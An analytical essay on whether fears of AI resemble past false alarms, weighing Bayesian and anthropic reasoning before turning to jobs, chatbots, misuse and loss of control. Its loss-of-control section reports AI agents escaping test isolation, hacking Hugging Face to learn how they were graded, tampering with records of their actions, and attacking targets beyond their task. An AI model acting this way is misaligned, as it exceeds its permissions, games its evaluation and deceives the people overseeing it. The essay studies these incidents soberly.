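But frequent false alarms don't make a danger less likely, just as a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast doesn't make a fire less likely. Suppose we would give some danger a 5% chance of being real before considering whether anyone had warned about it. If people always warn about real dangers but about only 10% of imaginary ones, a warning raises the chance to 34%. If they warn about 90% of imaginary ones, a warning still raises it slightly, to 5.5%. Landau-Taylor's argument gives us a reason to discount the warning, but we still have to estimate the danger in some other way.

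He largely accepts this. He thinks that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits and that we are surely closer to being able to destroy civilisation than we were in 1918.

His examples also differ in how far the fears came true. The war that Baldwin feared did come, and by Landau-Taylor's estimate it killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War. Cities were bombed as people had predicted, but civilisation did not end as they had feared. Landau-Taylor credits industry with solving the pollution problem, but he also says that most wealthy countries made companies install the remedies in the 1970s, so those alarms ended partly because governments acted on them. Nuclear war remains possible, so it is too early to call that fear a false alarm.

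### What a chosen list can show

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee, according to the blogger algon33 in *the doomers were right*. The essayist Scott Alexander objected to this comparison in 2024. Anyone can answer a list of false alarms with a list of dangers that people ignored for too long, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. The false alarms give us a useful rule only if they are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander doubted that anyone had shown this. The count of 88 supposed false alarms doesn't show it, because it didn't include a similar search for missed warnings.

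Even coffee is a doubtful example of a false alarm, because kings had some reason to worry about coffee houses. Charles II tried to close England's coffee houses in 1675 because he thought people were plotting against him there. In July 1789, a speech outside a Paris café helped set off the riots that ended with the storming of the Bastille.

Alexander admitted that people on his own side argue the same way. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day after the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. This shows that experts can be wrong to call something impossible, but they were right to call perpetual motion impossible.

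One of Alexander's readers offered a better defence of the coffee argument. People who cite coffee may be relying on a rule of thumb that most threats come to nothing when the person announcing them gains from being believed, as a salesman does when he frightens householders into buying lightning rods. The rule is sensible, but it applies equally to reassurance, since the companies that sold leaded petrol profited when people believed it was safe. To use the rule, we also have to know what the speaker stands to gain, which we can't learn from the history of coffee.

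In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, Malcolm and Simone Collins reply with a more promising method, comparing predictions of doom that came true with ones that didn't. One thing they look for is whether the people raising the alarm propose a solution others could act on. That may help us decide what to do, but it is a poor test of whether the danger exists. Doctors could do very little about plague in 1348, and it killed perhaps a third of Europe.

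We can learn little from a list of examples chosen to make a point. Suppose that a hundred technologies have frightened people and that half of the fears came true. A writer who wants nine false alarms has fifty to choose from. If the writer had instead drawn nine fears at random, the chance that all nine were false would be only about one in 760. Nine false alarms drawn at random would therefore be strong evidence that most fears are baseless, but a writer could hand-pick nine even if most fears had come true.

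Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, gives the same answer for a single new fear:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the list if the danger is real ÷ chance of seeing it if the danger is not real).

The old scares have already happened, so a writer can list them whether or not a new danger is real. Even if such a list were certain to appear when the danger is imaginary and 99% likely to appear when it is real, someone who had given the danger a 20% chance of being real would lower that only to 19.8% after seeing the list.

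### If the nine were a fair sample

Now suppose that Dossier had drawn its nine scares at random and that all nine were false. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the 18th century how to estimate the chance of an event from a short record. If it has happened *s* times in *n* trials, his rule of succession gives the chance that it will happen next time as

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With nine scares and no real danger among them, this is 1/11, or about 9%.

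To see why, suppose the long-run share of fears that come true is an unknown number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose also that each fear has its own random number between 0 and 1, and comes true if that number is lower than the unknown one. None of the nine fears so far came true, so their numbers were all higher, and the unknown number is the lowest of ten. The next fear comes true only if its number is the lowest of all eleven. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is one in eleven.

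Laplace's rule assumes we start out knowing nothing, so we would give the first scare an even chance of coming true. Someone who had already seen 98 false alarms and no real dangers would start at 1%, and nine more false alarms would bring the estimate down to 1 in 109. The 9% figure therefore depends on the starting assumption rather than measuring the risk, but it does show that nine false alarms, even honestly collected, are far too few to justify treating the tenth fear as certainly false.

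### What a one-in-eleven chance is worth

As before, a precaution is worth taking when *p* × *q* × *H* exceeds its cost. If the danger has a one-in-eleven chance of being real and the precaution would avert a fifth of a loss of 100, that product is

1/11 × 1/5 × 100 ≈ 1.8.

If the loss were $100 billion, the precaution would be worth up to about $1.8 billion. So a person who believes the fear is ten times as likely to be false as true could still have good reason to spend a considerable sum, though a precaution that costs $5 billion would be a waste of money on these figures.

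Someone can be right most of the time and still make bad decisions. In *Rock is Strong*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a story by Alexander about a security guard in a building that is rarely robbed. Whenever the guard hears a noise, it turns out to be the wind, and eventually he stops checking. If there is a noise every night and one robbery in ten years, he is right that it's the wind on about 3,649 nights out of 3,650. But his employer pays him to guard against that one robbery and, since he no longer checks, would do just as well without him.

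People might also spend less than the formula suggests. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) uses an economic model to find that a risk of human extinction always makes people more impatient. Everyone might die before a benefit arrives, so it makes sense to enjoy more now and invest less. A society that believes several catastrophes are possible may therefore have less incentive to pay to prevent any one of them, because another could come first and waste the money.

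### Which past cases should we compare?

The 9% also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases we compare the new one to. Laplace's rule gives very different probabilities for different sets, and the value of the precaution changes with the probability. The table keeps the loss at 100 and the share averted at a fifth.

| Past cases | Came true | Did not | Chance for the next case | Precaution worth up to |
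|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine scares | 0 | 9 | 9% | 1.8 |
| The nine scares plus asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs | 3 | 9 | 29% | 5.7 |
| The clear verdicts among the 88 supposed false alarms | 28 | 4 | 85% | 17 |
| Centuries of human existence, counting only extinction | 0 | 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.007 |

None of these is a fair sample, so we shouldn't adopt any of the percentages. The table also mixes different kinds of harm. Asbestos was a real danger, but it didn't threaten everyone. We can't multiply the chance that a fear turns out like asbestos by the loss from human extinction, because the probability and the loss must refer to the same event.

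The last row resembles an argument by the essayist Freddie deBoer, who thinks people are too ready to believe they live in special times. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, so any one century is only 0.033% of their history. Alexander disagrees in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* and suggests checking our estimates against past times when humanity came close to disaster. A simpler objection is that nobody could have built a nuclear weapon or engineered a virus in the first 2,999 centuries, so those centuries are a poor guide to what such technologies will do.

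People who disagree about AI often disagree about the reference class, the set of past cases to compare it with. In a discussion of *the technology bucket error*, one commenter argued that we must compare an untested technology with all technology, because a narrower class contains few cases and we don't yet know that the new technology belongs in it. A similar dispute arose over *contra hanson on ai risk*, a response to the economist Robin Hanson. One participant thought that new advances in AI might keep resembling ordinary economic progress, but might also turn out slightly worse than nuclear weapons. Someone replied that this participant had complained about the use of historical trends without offering any other basis for an estimate.

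A broad class has more cases than a narrow one, but it can leave out something important. Suppose a company has developed a new painkiller that acts on the brain the same way as morphine. If 2 of the last 100 new medicines proved addictive, Laplace's rule gives the drug a 3% chance of being addictive. If 8 of the last 10 morphine-like drugs did, the rule gives 75%. The second figure comes from a tenth as many cases, but a doctor would still prefer it, because we know how morphine causes addiction and the new drug works the same way. If we knew only that the company had developed a new medicine, the broad class would be the sensible choice.

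Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, takes a similar view of the popular saying in his title. Most predicted catastrophes don't arrive, so expecting things to continue roughly as they are is reasonable. But this expectation works badly when something without a close precedent happens, because experts may hold to it until the evidence against it is overwhelming.

### Can a tiny chance justify anything?

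If a 9% chance of losing 100 justifies spending 1.8, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion justifies spending 200. Anyone could then demand money by inventing a large enough disaster. Suppose a stranger says that eight billion people will die unless we pay for a ritual. Even if we think he has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, the ritual saves eight lives on average. Philosophers call this kind of demand Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God even if God is unlikely to exist.

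There is no generally accepted rule for how small a probability we may ignore. But when a threat has no evidence behind it, the opposite threat is usually just as likely. A ritual meant to save eight billion people might kill them instead, and if both outcomes are equally likely, they cancel out. We need some reason to think that a precaution is more likely to help than to harm.

The objection is strongest against someone who admits that the danger is extremely unlikely and relies on the size of the loss. It is weak against a danger with a one-in-eleven chance, or even one in a hundred. People insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that in any given year, and this is widely considered sensible.

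### Nobody records an extinction

Every prediction of the end of the world has been wrong, but nobody could ever truthfully say otherwise, because if one had come true, nobody would be left to say so.

*Observer selection effects* describes a similar problem that the statistician Abraham Wald worked on during the Second World War. To decide where to armour its aircraft, the American military had counted the bullet holes in planes that returned from missions. Wald advised armouring the places where those planes had no holes, because planes hit there hadn't come back and their damage couldn't be counted.

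*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applies this reasoning to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. If 1,000 inhabited planets each have an even chance of an enormous eruption in a given period, 500 of them have one. If people survive only one such eruption in ten, they survive on 50 of those planets, as well as on the 500 without an eruption. So of the 550 planets that still have historians, only 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their records. (The match with Laplace's answer is a coincidence.) The true chance was one in two, so the historians would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

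The error is larger for deadlier events. If nobody ever survived an eruption, historians would have no record of eruptions, however common they were. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that we should have no confidence in an estimate based on history of how likely an event is if it is certain to wipe out humanity. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that no survivor can observe.

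Ćirković and colleagues use the idea to criticise a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years with more energy than any planned machine could produce, and both are still here. Ćirković's group objects that we would find them still here even if such collisions often destroyed planets.

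Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to avoid this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). If cosmic disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, since those had more time to produce life before a disaster. The Earth formed fairly late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years.

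### Why survival still counts for something

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that this correction is unnecessary. He accepts that survivors of a dangerous history will find few disasters in their records. But their long survival is itself evidence that disasters are rare, and he shows that the two effects cancel out.

Imagine two million planets. Half are high-risk, with an eruption in one period out of two on average, and half are low-risk, with an eruption in one period out of eleven. Every eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone on the planet. After eleven periods, a historian finds exactly one eruption in her planet's records and wants to know which kind of planet she lives on.

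About 5,370 of the million high-risk planets would have exactly one eruption, and people would survive it on 537 of them. About 385,500 low-risk planets would have exactly one, and people would survive it on 38,550. So the historian is about 72 times as likely to live on a low-risk planet as on a high-risk one, and she is right to take her records at face value. The eruptions kill everyone on nine-tenths of the planets in each group, so the ratio between the groups stays the same.

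The anthropic shadow argument is correct about the high-risk planets. Their surviving historians find only about one eruption in eleven periods, so they underestimate the risk. But people survive all eleven periods on only about 1,400 of the high-risk planets, compared with 391,000 of the low-risk ones.

Thomas also asks us to imagine Jill, who watches the Earth from the safety of Mars. She could have seen the Earth destroyed, so her observations aren't limited to cases in which it survived. If she sees that life on Earth has lasted a long time, she may conclude that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything relevant that she knows, so he should reach the same conclusion. His evidence supports it just as well, even though he couldn't have observed anything else.

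Thomas assumes that we should trust known chances in the ordinary way even when an event affects how many observers there will be, which he admits is controversial. Still, his reply seems right to me about natural risks. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural disasters had a one-in-14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, we would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long.

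None of this helps much with a new technology, because the record is short. The first nuclear weapons were built about 81 years ago. If the risk of a catastrophic nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be 44%. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be 92%. Going 81 years without such a war is only about twice as likely at the lower risk, so it is weak evidence that the risk is that low. The difference matters a great deal, because a risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century. Ćirković and colleagues also say that deep history is generally little use for estimating dangers that people create.

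Near misses can be more informative than years without a disaster. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President John F. Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If the lower figure was right, the risk from that crisis alone, spread over the years since 1945, averages about 0.4% a year. Kennedy's estimate was a guess, and a nuclear war need not have killed everyone. But the estimate was at least based on an actual crisis, whereas 81 years without a nuclear war could be due to safety or to luck.

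### How to tell a real danger from a false alarm

If neither old scares nor our own survival can settle the question, we have to look at the new fear itself. It helps to know whether anyone has explained how the harm would happen. Molina and Rowland described, step by step, how CFCs would destroy ozone, and other scientists could test those steps in a laboratory or from an aircraft. The doctors who warned about bicycle face never explained convincingly how balancing on a bicycle could permanently change a person's expression.

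A detailed mechanism can still be wrong, but evidence can show where, which it can't do for a mere feeling that technology has gone too far. The theory of nuclear winter, for example, requires smoke from burning cities to rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight for years. Landau-Taylor points out that smoke from the burning oil wells of the 1991 Gulf War didn't rise as predicted, and that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 did reach the stratosphere but cleared sooner than in the models. This counts against the more extreme forecasts, but it doesn't settle what hundreds of burning cities would do.

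Early signs are even more informative. If a danger is real, we can often expect smaller or partial harms before the worst ones, such as the deaths at the plants that made the lead additive. A lack of early signs is reassuring only if someone has looked for them and they would have had time to appear. For example, a study of asbestos workers in their first five years on the job would have found very little harm.

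It also matters how often the people giving the warning have been right, counting their false alarms as well as their successes. Suppose one toxicologist has warned about 100 drugs, 8 of which proved harmful, and another has warned about 10, 6 of which proved harmful. A new warning from the second deserves much more attention, even though the first has been right about more drugs.

We can check a warning in this way only if it includes a date or a measurable outcome. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines did occur, but they killed far fewer people than that. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years, after inflation. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576.07. These failed predictions are good reason to be sceptical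 of Ehrlich's forecasts about resources, though Simon was lucky, since he would have lost the same bet in many other decades.

Landau-Taylor complains that the most careful prophets avoid giving dates, so nobody can prove them wrong. He has a point, but refusing to give a date can also be honest. A geologist may know that a fault will cause an earthquake without knowing the year. She can still predict things that people can check sooner, such as how much strain instruments will measure along the fault.

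With enough evidence of this kind, our choice of old scares to start from matters much less. Suppose we start with a one in eleven chance that the new danger is real, or odds of 1 to 10. Suppose also, using percentages I invented, that 80% of real dangers have a mechanism that survives expert scrutiny, compared with 20% of false alarms, and that researchers find early signs of 60% of real dangers but only 10% of false alarms. If the new fear has both, the odds rise by a factor of four and then six, to 24 to 10, or a 71% chance. If it has neither, the chance falls to about 1%. This calculation treats the two kinds of evidence as independent, which they rarely are. Researchers who already believe in a mechanism are more likely to look for early signs of harm, and more likely to think they have found them.

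## Do present fears about AI look like past panics?

On 6 June 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a long essay on the website of his firm, a16z. He complained of "hysterical fear and paranoia" about AI and compared it to a moral panic (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). His essay already contained much of what people wrote about an AI panic in September 2026.

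### The case that it is a panic

Andreessen claimed that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. This is too strong, since Heisel found no panic over the telephone. But Andreessen accepted that many technologies have done harm and that a panic can start from a legitimate concern. He objected that panic inflates the concern until people can't deal sensibly with the real part of it. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* also concedes that calling a reaction a "technopanic" doesn't mean the technology is harmless.

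He also asked people who fear that AI will kill everyone to state a testable hypothesis, say what would prove them wrong, and explain how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. He thought they mostly had no answer except that nobody could prove it wouldn't happen.

Three years later, Hammer compared the alarm to the Salem witch trials and to the lockdowns, school closures and mask mandates of the Covid-19 pandemic. The pandemic comparison gives his case little support, because the danger was real. People still argue about whether those measures were excessive, but the virus killed more than a million Americans, whereas the witches in Salem didn't exist.

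In *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026), the columnist Marie Boran recalls 1940s newspapers warning that the first electronic computers could become "the monster in control". She also cites George Gaskell of the London School of Economics, who argued in 1999 that the amount of media coverage predicted public fear of a technology, while the actual risk did not. If he was right, public fear is poor evidence of whether a technology is dangerous or safe, because newspapers cover real dangers as well as false ones.

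### Do the companies gain from alarm?

Andreessen borrowed an idea that economists call "Baptists and bootleggers". When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers gained from it because they sold alcohol illegally. He thought sincere people who worry about AI are the Baptists, and the bootleggers are companies hoping for rules that keep out competitors and researchers whose salaries depend on AI being dangerous.

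Critics made similar charges after the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *AI alarmism is all too human* (Pitcher, 2026) suggests that someone from the industry predicts doom whenever AI drops out of the news, because attention brings investment. *A Few Stray 'Terminators' Are Worth Blocking Leftists* (RedState, 2026) reports the suspicion that large companies want expensive regulation because start-ups couldn't afford it.

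It is reasonable in principle to suspect that large AI companies want regulation because it would hurt smaller competitors. A $10 million safety audit is a trivial cost for a company with sales of $50 billion, but it would bankrupt a start-up with sales of $5 million. We can check the suspicion by reading who has to pay under the proposed rule. Large companies gain an advantage if every developer has to pay for the audit, but if only developers of the most expensive models do, the rule falls mainly on the companies accused of wanting it.

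The theory that companies spread alarm to attract attention explains resignations less well. Coxon gave up a lucrative job, and a company seeking investors has no obvious reason to want its staff to call it reckless. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* reports that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies supported a slowdown. It accepts that people should question the claims of a company about to go public, but argues that they can't dismiss those claims out of hand.

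Andreessen advised people to watch what AI developers do instead of what they say, since they keep building what they call dangerous. This does show that their fear isn't strong enough to make them stop, but they may be frightened and still carry on if they believe a less careful rival would build it anyway. Andreessen has a financial interest too, because his firm invests in AI companies, and we can't learn how dangerous AI is from his motives or the developers'.

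### Warnings from the people who build it

In most of the media panics, including the one over comics, the people who raised the alarm were doctors, teachers or politicians who had no part in making the product. Boran concedes that it is new for the loudest alarms about AI to come from the people who build it, and Picardo also finds this unusual.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work and stayed at the company, said that Coxon was correct and put the chance of human extinction above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, who sees a "meaningful risk" that people will irreversibly lose control of AI very soon.

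The closest precedent for present fears about AI is the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research, whose organisers worked in the field and overestimated the danger. People who build a technology know how it works better than a columnist does, but they can still be wrong about it, and they may overestimate how quickly it will change the world. Their warnings deserve more attention than doctors' warnings about bicycle face, but they shouldn't be accepted automatically.

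People who fear AI have also begun to answer Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains step by step how AI progress could become much faster. It names four things that could prevent this and lists the measurements that would show whether it has started. Some of those measurements could provide evidence against the fear of such a speedup.

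Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that the idea of imminent superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task) combines claims about direction with claims about speed and scale. Someone can accept that AI will do more and more of the work of building AI, yet doubt that it will transform the world within a few years. He also thinks it is wrong to dismiss the people who expect such rapid change as charlatans, because they include AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records.

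### The five criteria

Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda's criteria for a moral panic are concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility. People are certainly concerned about AI. Hammer cites a Politico poll of September 2026 in which 63% of Americans thought AI had the potential to "destroy humanity". But a person can think AI has that potential without expecting it to happen, just as a person can with nuclear weapons.

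There is also hostility on both sides. Some critics treat the heads of AI companies as villains, and RedState quotes a post claiming that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill against superintelligence would send some developers to prison for 20 years. President Trump blamed the alarm on "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". His supporters have focused on effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. Stanley Cohen's Mods and Rockers were teenagers with little power to defend themselves. Effective altruists are closer to that position than the companies are, so anyone looking for a moral panic could also look among those who deny the danger.

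People only partly agree that AI is a serious threat. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans think it could destroy humanity, and Sanders spoke at the same event as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. But the president calls the fear a hoax, and prominent scientists reject it. Goode and Ben-Yehuda didn't require everyone to agree, so fear of AI may meet their consensus criterion, but less clearly than fear of comics did.

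Volatility is hard to establish before a panic has ended. Hammer says opinion changed greatly in less than a year, but he compares the Politico question about destroying humanity with a December 2025 question about whether people wanted data centres. Answers to different questions can't show a change. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question for years. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose suddenly from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, but had fallen only to 50% by 2025. Boran's prediction that someone will write a column about the "Great AI Panic of the 2020s" in 30 years' time can't be checked yet.

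That leaves disproportion, which depends on the size of the danger. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is

0.1 × 8 billion = 800 million,

and it would be hard to worry too much. If the chance is one in a million, the expected number is 8,000, about a fifth of the number of people who die on American roads in a year. The same headlines, polls and bills in Congress could be a weak response to the first danger and an absurd one to the second.

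It is circular to call the fear of extinction a moral panic without first showing that the probability of extinction is very low. Anyone who has shown that has already won the argument and doesn't need the label. The opposite mistake is to treat a poll of frightened people as a measurement of the risk.

People also fear several things about AI, and the alarm may be excessive for some and too weak for others. Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* argues that talk of an apocalypse draws attention away from problems AI already causes. Whether or not that is true, we can't learn much about the other fears from evidence about one.

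### Jobs

Andreessen argues that people who expect mass unemployment wrongly assume a fixed amount of work to do, and overlook the new jobs that cheaper goods make possible. Dossier gives the example of the sewing machine, which people expected to ruin seamstresses but which led to a clothing industry that employed far more of them.

This is a good account of most past machines, but Andreessen goes further and claims that every major new technology has brought more jobs at higher wages. Yet British workers waited decades for the higher wages. His argument is also weakest for a machine that can do everything people do. He replies that new industries would hire both people and AI, and that the cycle would repeat if AI took over those jobs too. But if an AI can translate a document for 50 cents, no employer will pay a person $50 for an equally good translation. People might still find work,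 because there may not be enough computers to do every task, but his argument doesn't guarantee that the work would pay well.

The closest past case may be the automation of American telephone exchanges, which hurt existing operators more than young women looking for their first job. With AI, the first signs of trouble have appeared among the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, all at Stanford, studied American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) and found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, found employment in this group 19% below that of its peers.

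This figure compares employment in two groups of occupations, and doesn't mean that 19% of young people lost their jobs. If each group starts with 100 young workers, and the exposed group falls to 90 while the other rises to 111, employment is 19% lower in the exposed group even though the total has increased. The young people who couldn't become programmers may have found other work, as young women did when telephone companies stopped hiring operators. They may also have settled for worse jobs, which a count of jobs wouldn't show.

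The effects of AI are also hard to separate from those of other events in those years. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. The Stanford economists tried to account for this by comparing workers of different ages within the same company, so that a company's general troubles would affect every age group. That helps, but companies in trouble often stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone.

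The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined official records with surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found that chatbots had hardly changed anyone's pay or hours. Their data end in 2024, before companies had AI agents that could work alone for hours. Danish companies may also have adjusted more slowly than American ones.

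There is some evidence of harm to beginners in certain occupations but, according to the title of the Stanford update, no widespread displacement. In an Irish survey that Boran cites, 71% of people were worried about their jobs. That is high compared with the losses so far, but people worry about their future. The number of bank tellers was still rising in 2008, and tellers would have been wrong to feel safe for that reason.

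### Children and companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend or partner. In a 2025 survey by the American charity Common Sense Media, 72% of teenagers said they had used one at least once, and about half used one regularly. The closest past case is social media, about which researchers still disagree. Companion chatbots also somewhat resemble radio, which reached children inside their homes too.

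The most alarming evidence comes from individual deaths. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Families have brought similar cases against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. In November 2025 the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

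Nobody could check Fredric Wertham's claims about comics until his private notes became available, but a chatbot company usually has a record of the whole conversation. A court can read that record and see whether the chatbot gave a vulnerable child terrible advice. The record can't show what the child would have done without that advice, but a company shouldn't need that proof before it fixes the product. Hammer agrees that no chatbot should tell a troubled girl how to harm herself, even though he thinks the wider alarm is baseless.

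It is much harder to say how common the harm is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with clear signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. But about 5% of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so a group that large would include many such people even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. OpenAI's figure shows how many people a good or bad answer could affect, not how many became suicidal because of ChatGPT.

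Experiments have mostly involved adults. In one series of studies, people's loneliness fell about as much after talking to a companion chatbot as after talking to another person. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 981 adults, the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it, so people who were already lonely may have used it more. Mary Preston's 1941 study of radio had the same weakness.

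Both results could be right. A chatbot might comfort someone for an evening and still keep him from making friends over a year. Until researchers follow children for that long, there is good reason to worry about the most vulnerable ones and little evidence about the average child.

### Misuse

Some people fear that AI will help criminals or terrorists do things that once required experts. In 1979 the American government persuaded a court to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and the magazine published the article. Nobody is known to have built a bomb with its help, because knowing how a bomb works doesn't provide the plutonium, factory or skilled staff.

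Something similar may be true of biological weapons. In a trial by the research organisation Active Site, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks like those involved in producing a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use AI chatbots and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. The results, published in 2026, showed no significant difference on the main measure. 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

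This is better evidence than any test in which an AI answers exam questions, because it measured what people could do with their hands. But 5.2% and 6.6% are only four and five people, so researchers would probably miss even a substantial effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' best estimate from the combined results was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a moderate reduction to more than doubling. The participants used models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a comparable trial with the models of 2026.

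A cyberattack doesn't require a scarce material such as plutonium. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's own scale, seven months after it first treated a model as "High". It limited access to the model's full abilities. OpenAI was judging its own product, but the classification made that product harder to sell.

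A biological attack would be harder to stop than a cyberattack. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could help programmers repair software as fast as it helps others attack it. AI could also speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into each person. Cyberattacks are still the more immediate danger, because AI seems to make biological attacks only a little easier so far.

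### Loss of control

Boran compares the fear that AI will escape human control to the fear of "grey goo". In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that would copy themselves until they consumed all life on Earth. By 2004 he wished he had never used the phrase. Nobody had built such a machine or knew how to, and Britain's Royal Society had concluded that the danger was too remote for regulators to worry about.

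AI agents do exist, so a laboratory leak may be a closer comparison. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well about 1,200 agents could attack computer systems. It had meant to keep them apart from one another and from the internet, but they communicated, got online without permission and broke into the company Hugging Face, where they obtained private information. Chan and colleagues report that the agents also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of the agents took part and judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

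That month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests its staff had set up wrongly. These cases don't show how often this happens, because neither company has said how many similar tests ended without trouble.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has measured how often something similar happens in a simulation. In results that The Next Web reported in September 2026, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks, so ordinary users should see this much less often. But the newer model did it more than four times as often as the older one, though ideally a more capable system would be better at keeping to its instructions.

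In July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how their work was being graded, though their operators had not asked them to. Whether the agents wanted anything is debatable, but the attack is evidence against Andreessen's 2023 claim that AI is "controlled by people" and has no more goals than a toaster.

Sceptics can fairly reply that these agents were trained and told to hack, so it isn't surprising that they hacked the wrong target. They did limited damage and people stopped them. Cheating on a test is also a long way from taking over the world. We would expect early incidents like these if the larger danger were real, but we might also see them if AI remained an unreliable tool that people could always switch off.

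### Could AI progress run away?

The step from a cheating agent to one that nobody can stop depends on how quickly AI improves. Chan and colleagues' paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

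One present fear is of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and years of progress happen in months. Anthropic reported that its systems completed 26% of its AI research with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. A few thousand people now do such research at the leading companies. Once AI systems can match these experts and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single company's computers could do the work of millions of researchers.

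More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries come first. Economists summarise this with a number, *r*, which is roughly how many times the software doubles in efficiency when the total amount of research ever done doubles. To get one more doubling, researchers have to multiply that total by 2^(1/*r*). If AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the workforce. So each doubling takes

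2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is 0.8, each takes 19% longer than the last and progress fades. If it is 1.5, each takes 21% less time.

Suppose that *r* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes four months. The second takes 3.2 months and the third 2.5. After ten doublings, about 17 months from the start, progress is ten times as fast. The paper cites estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. It also concludes that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if nothing else slows it.

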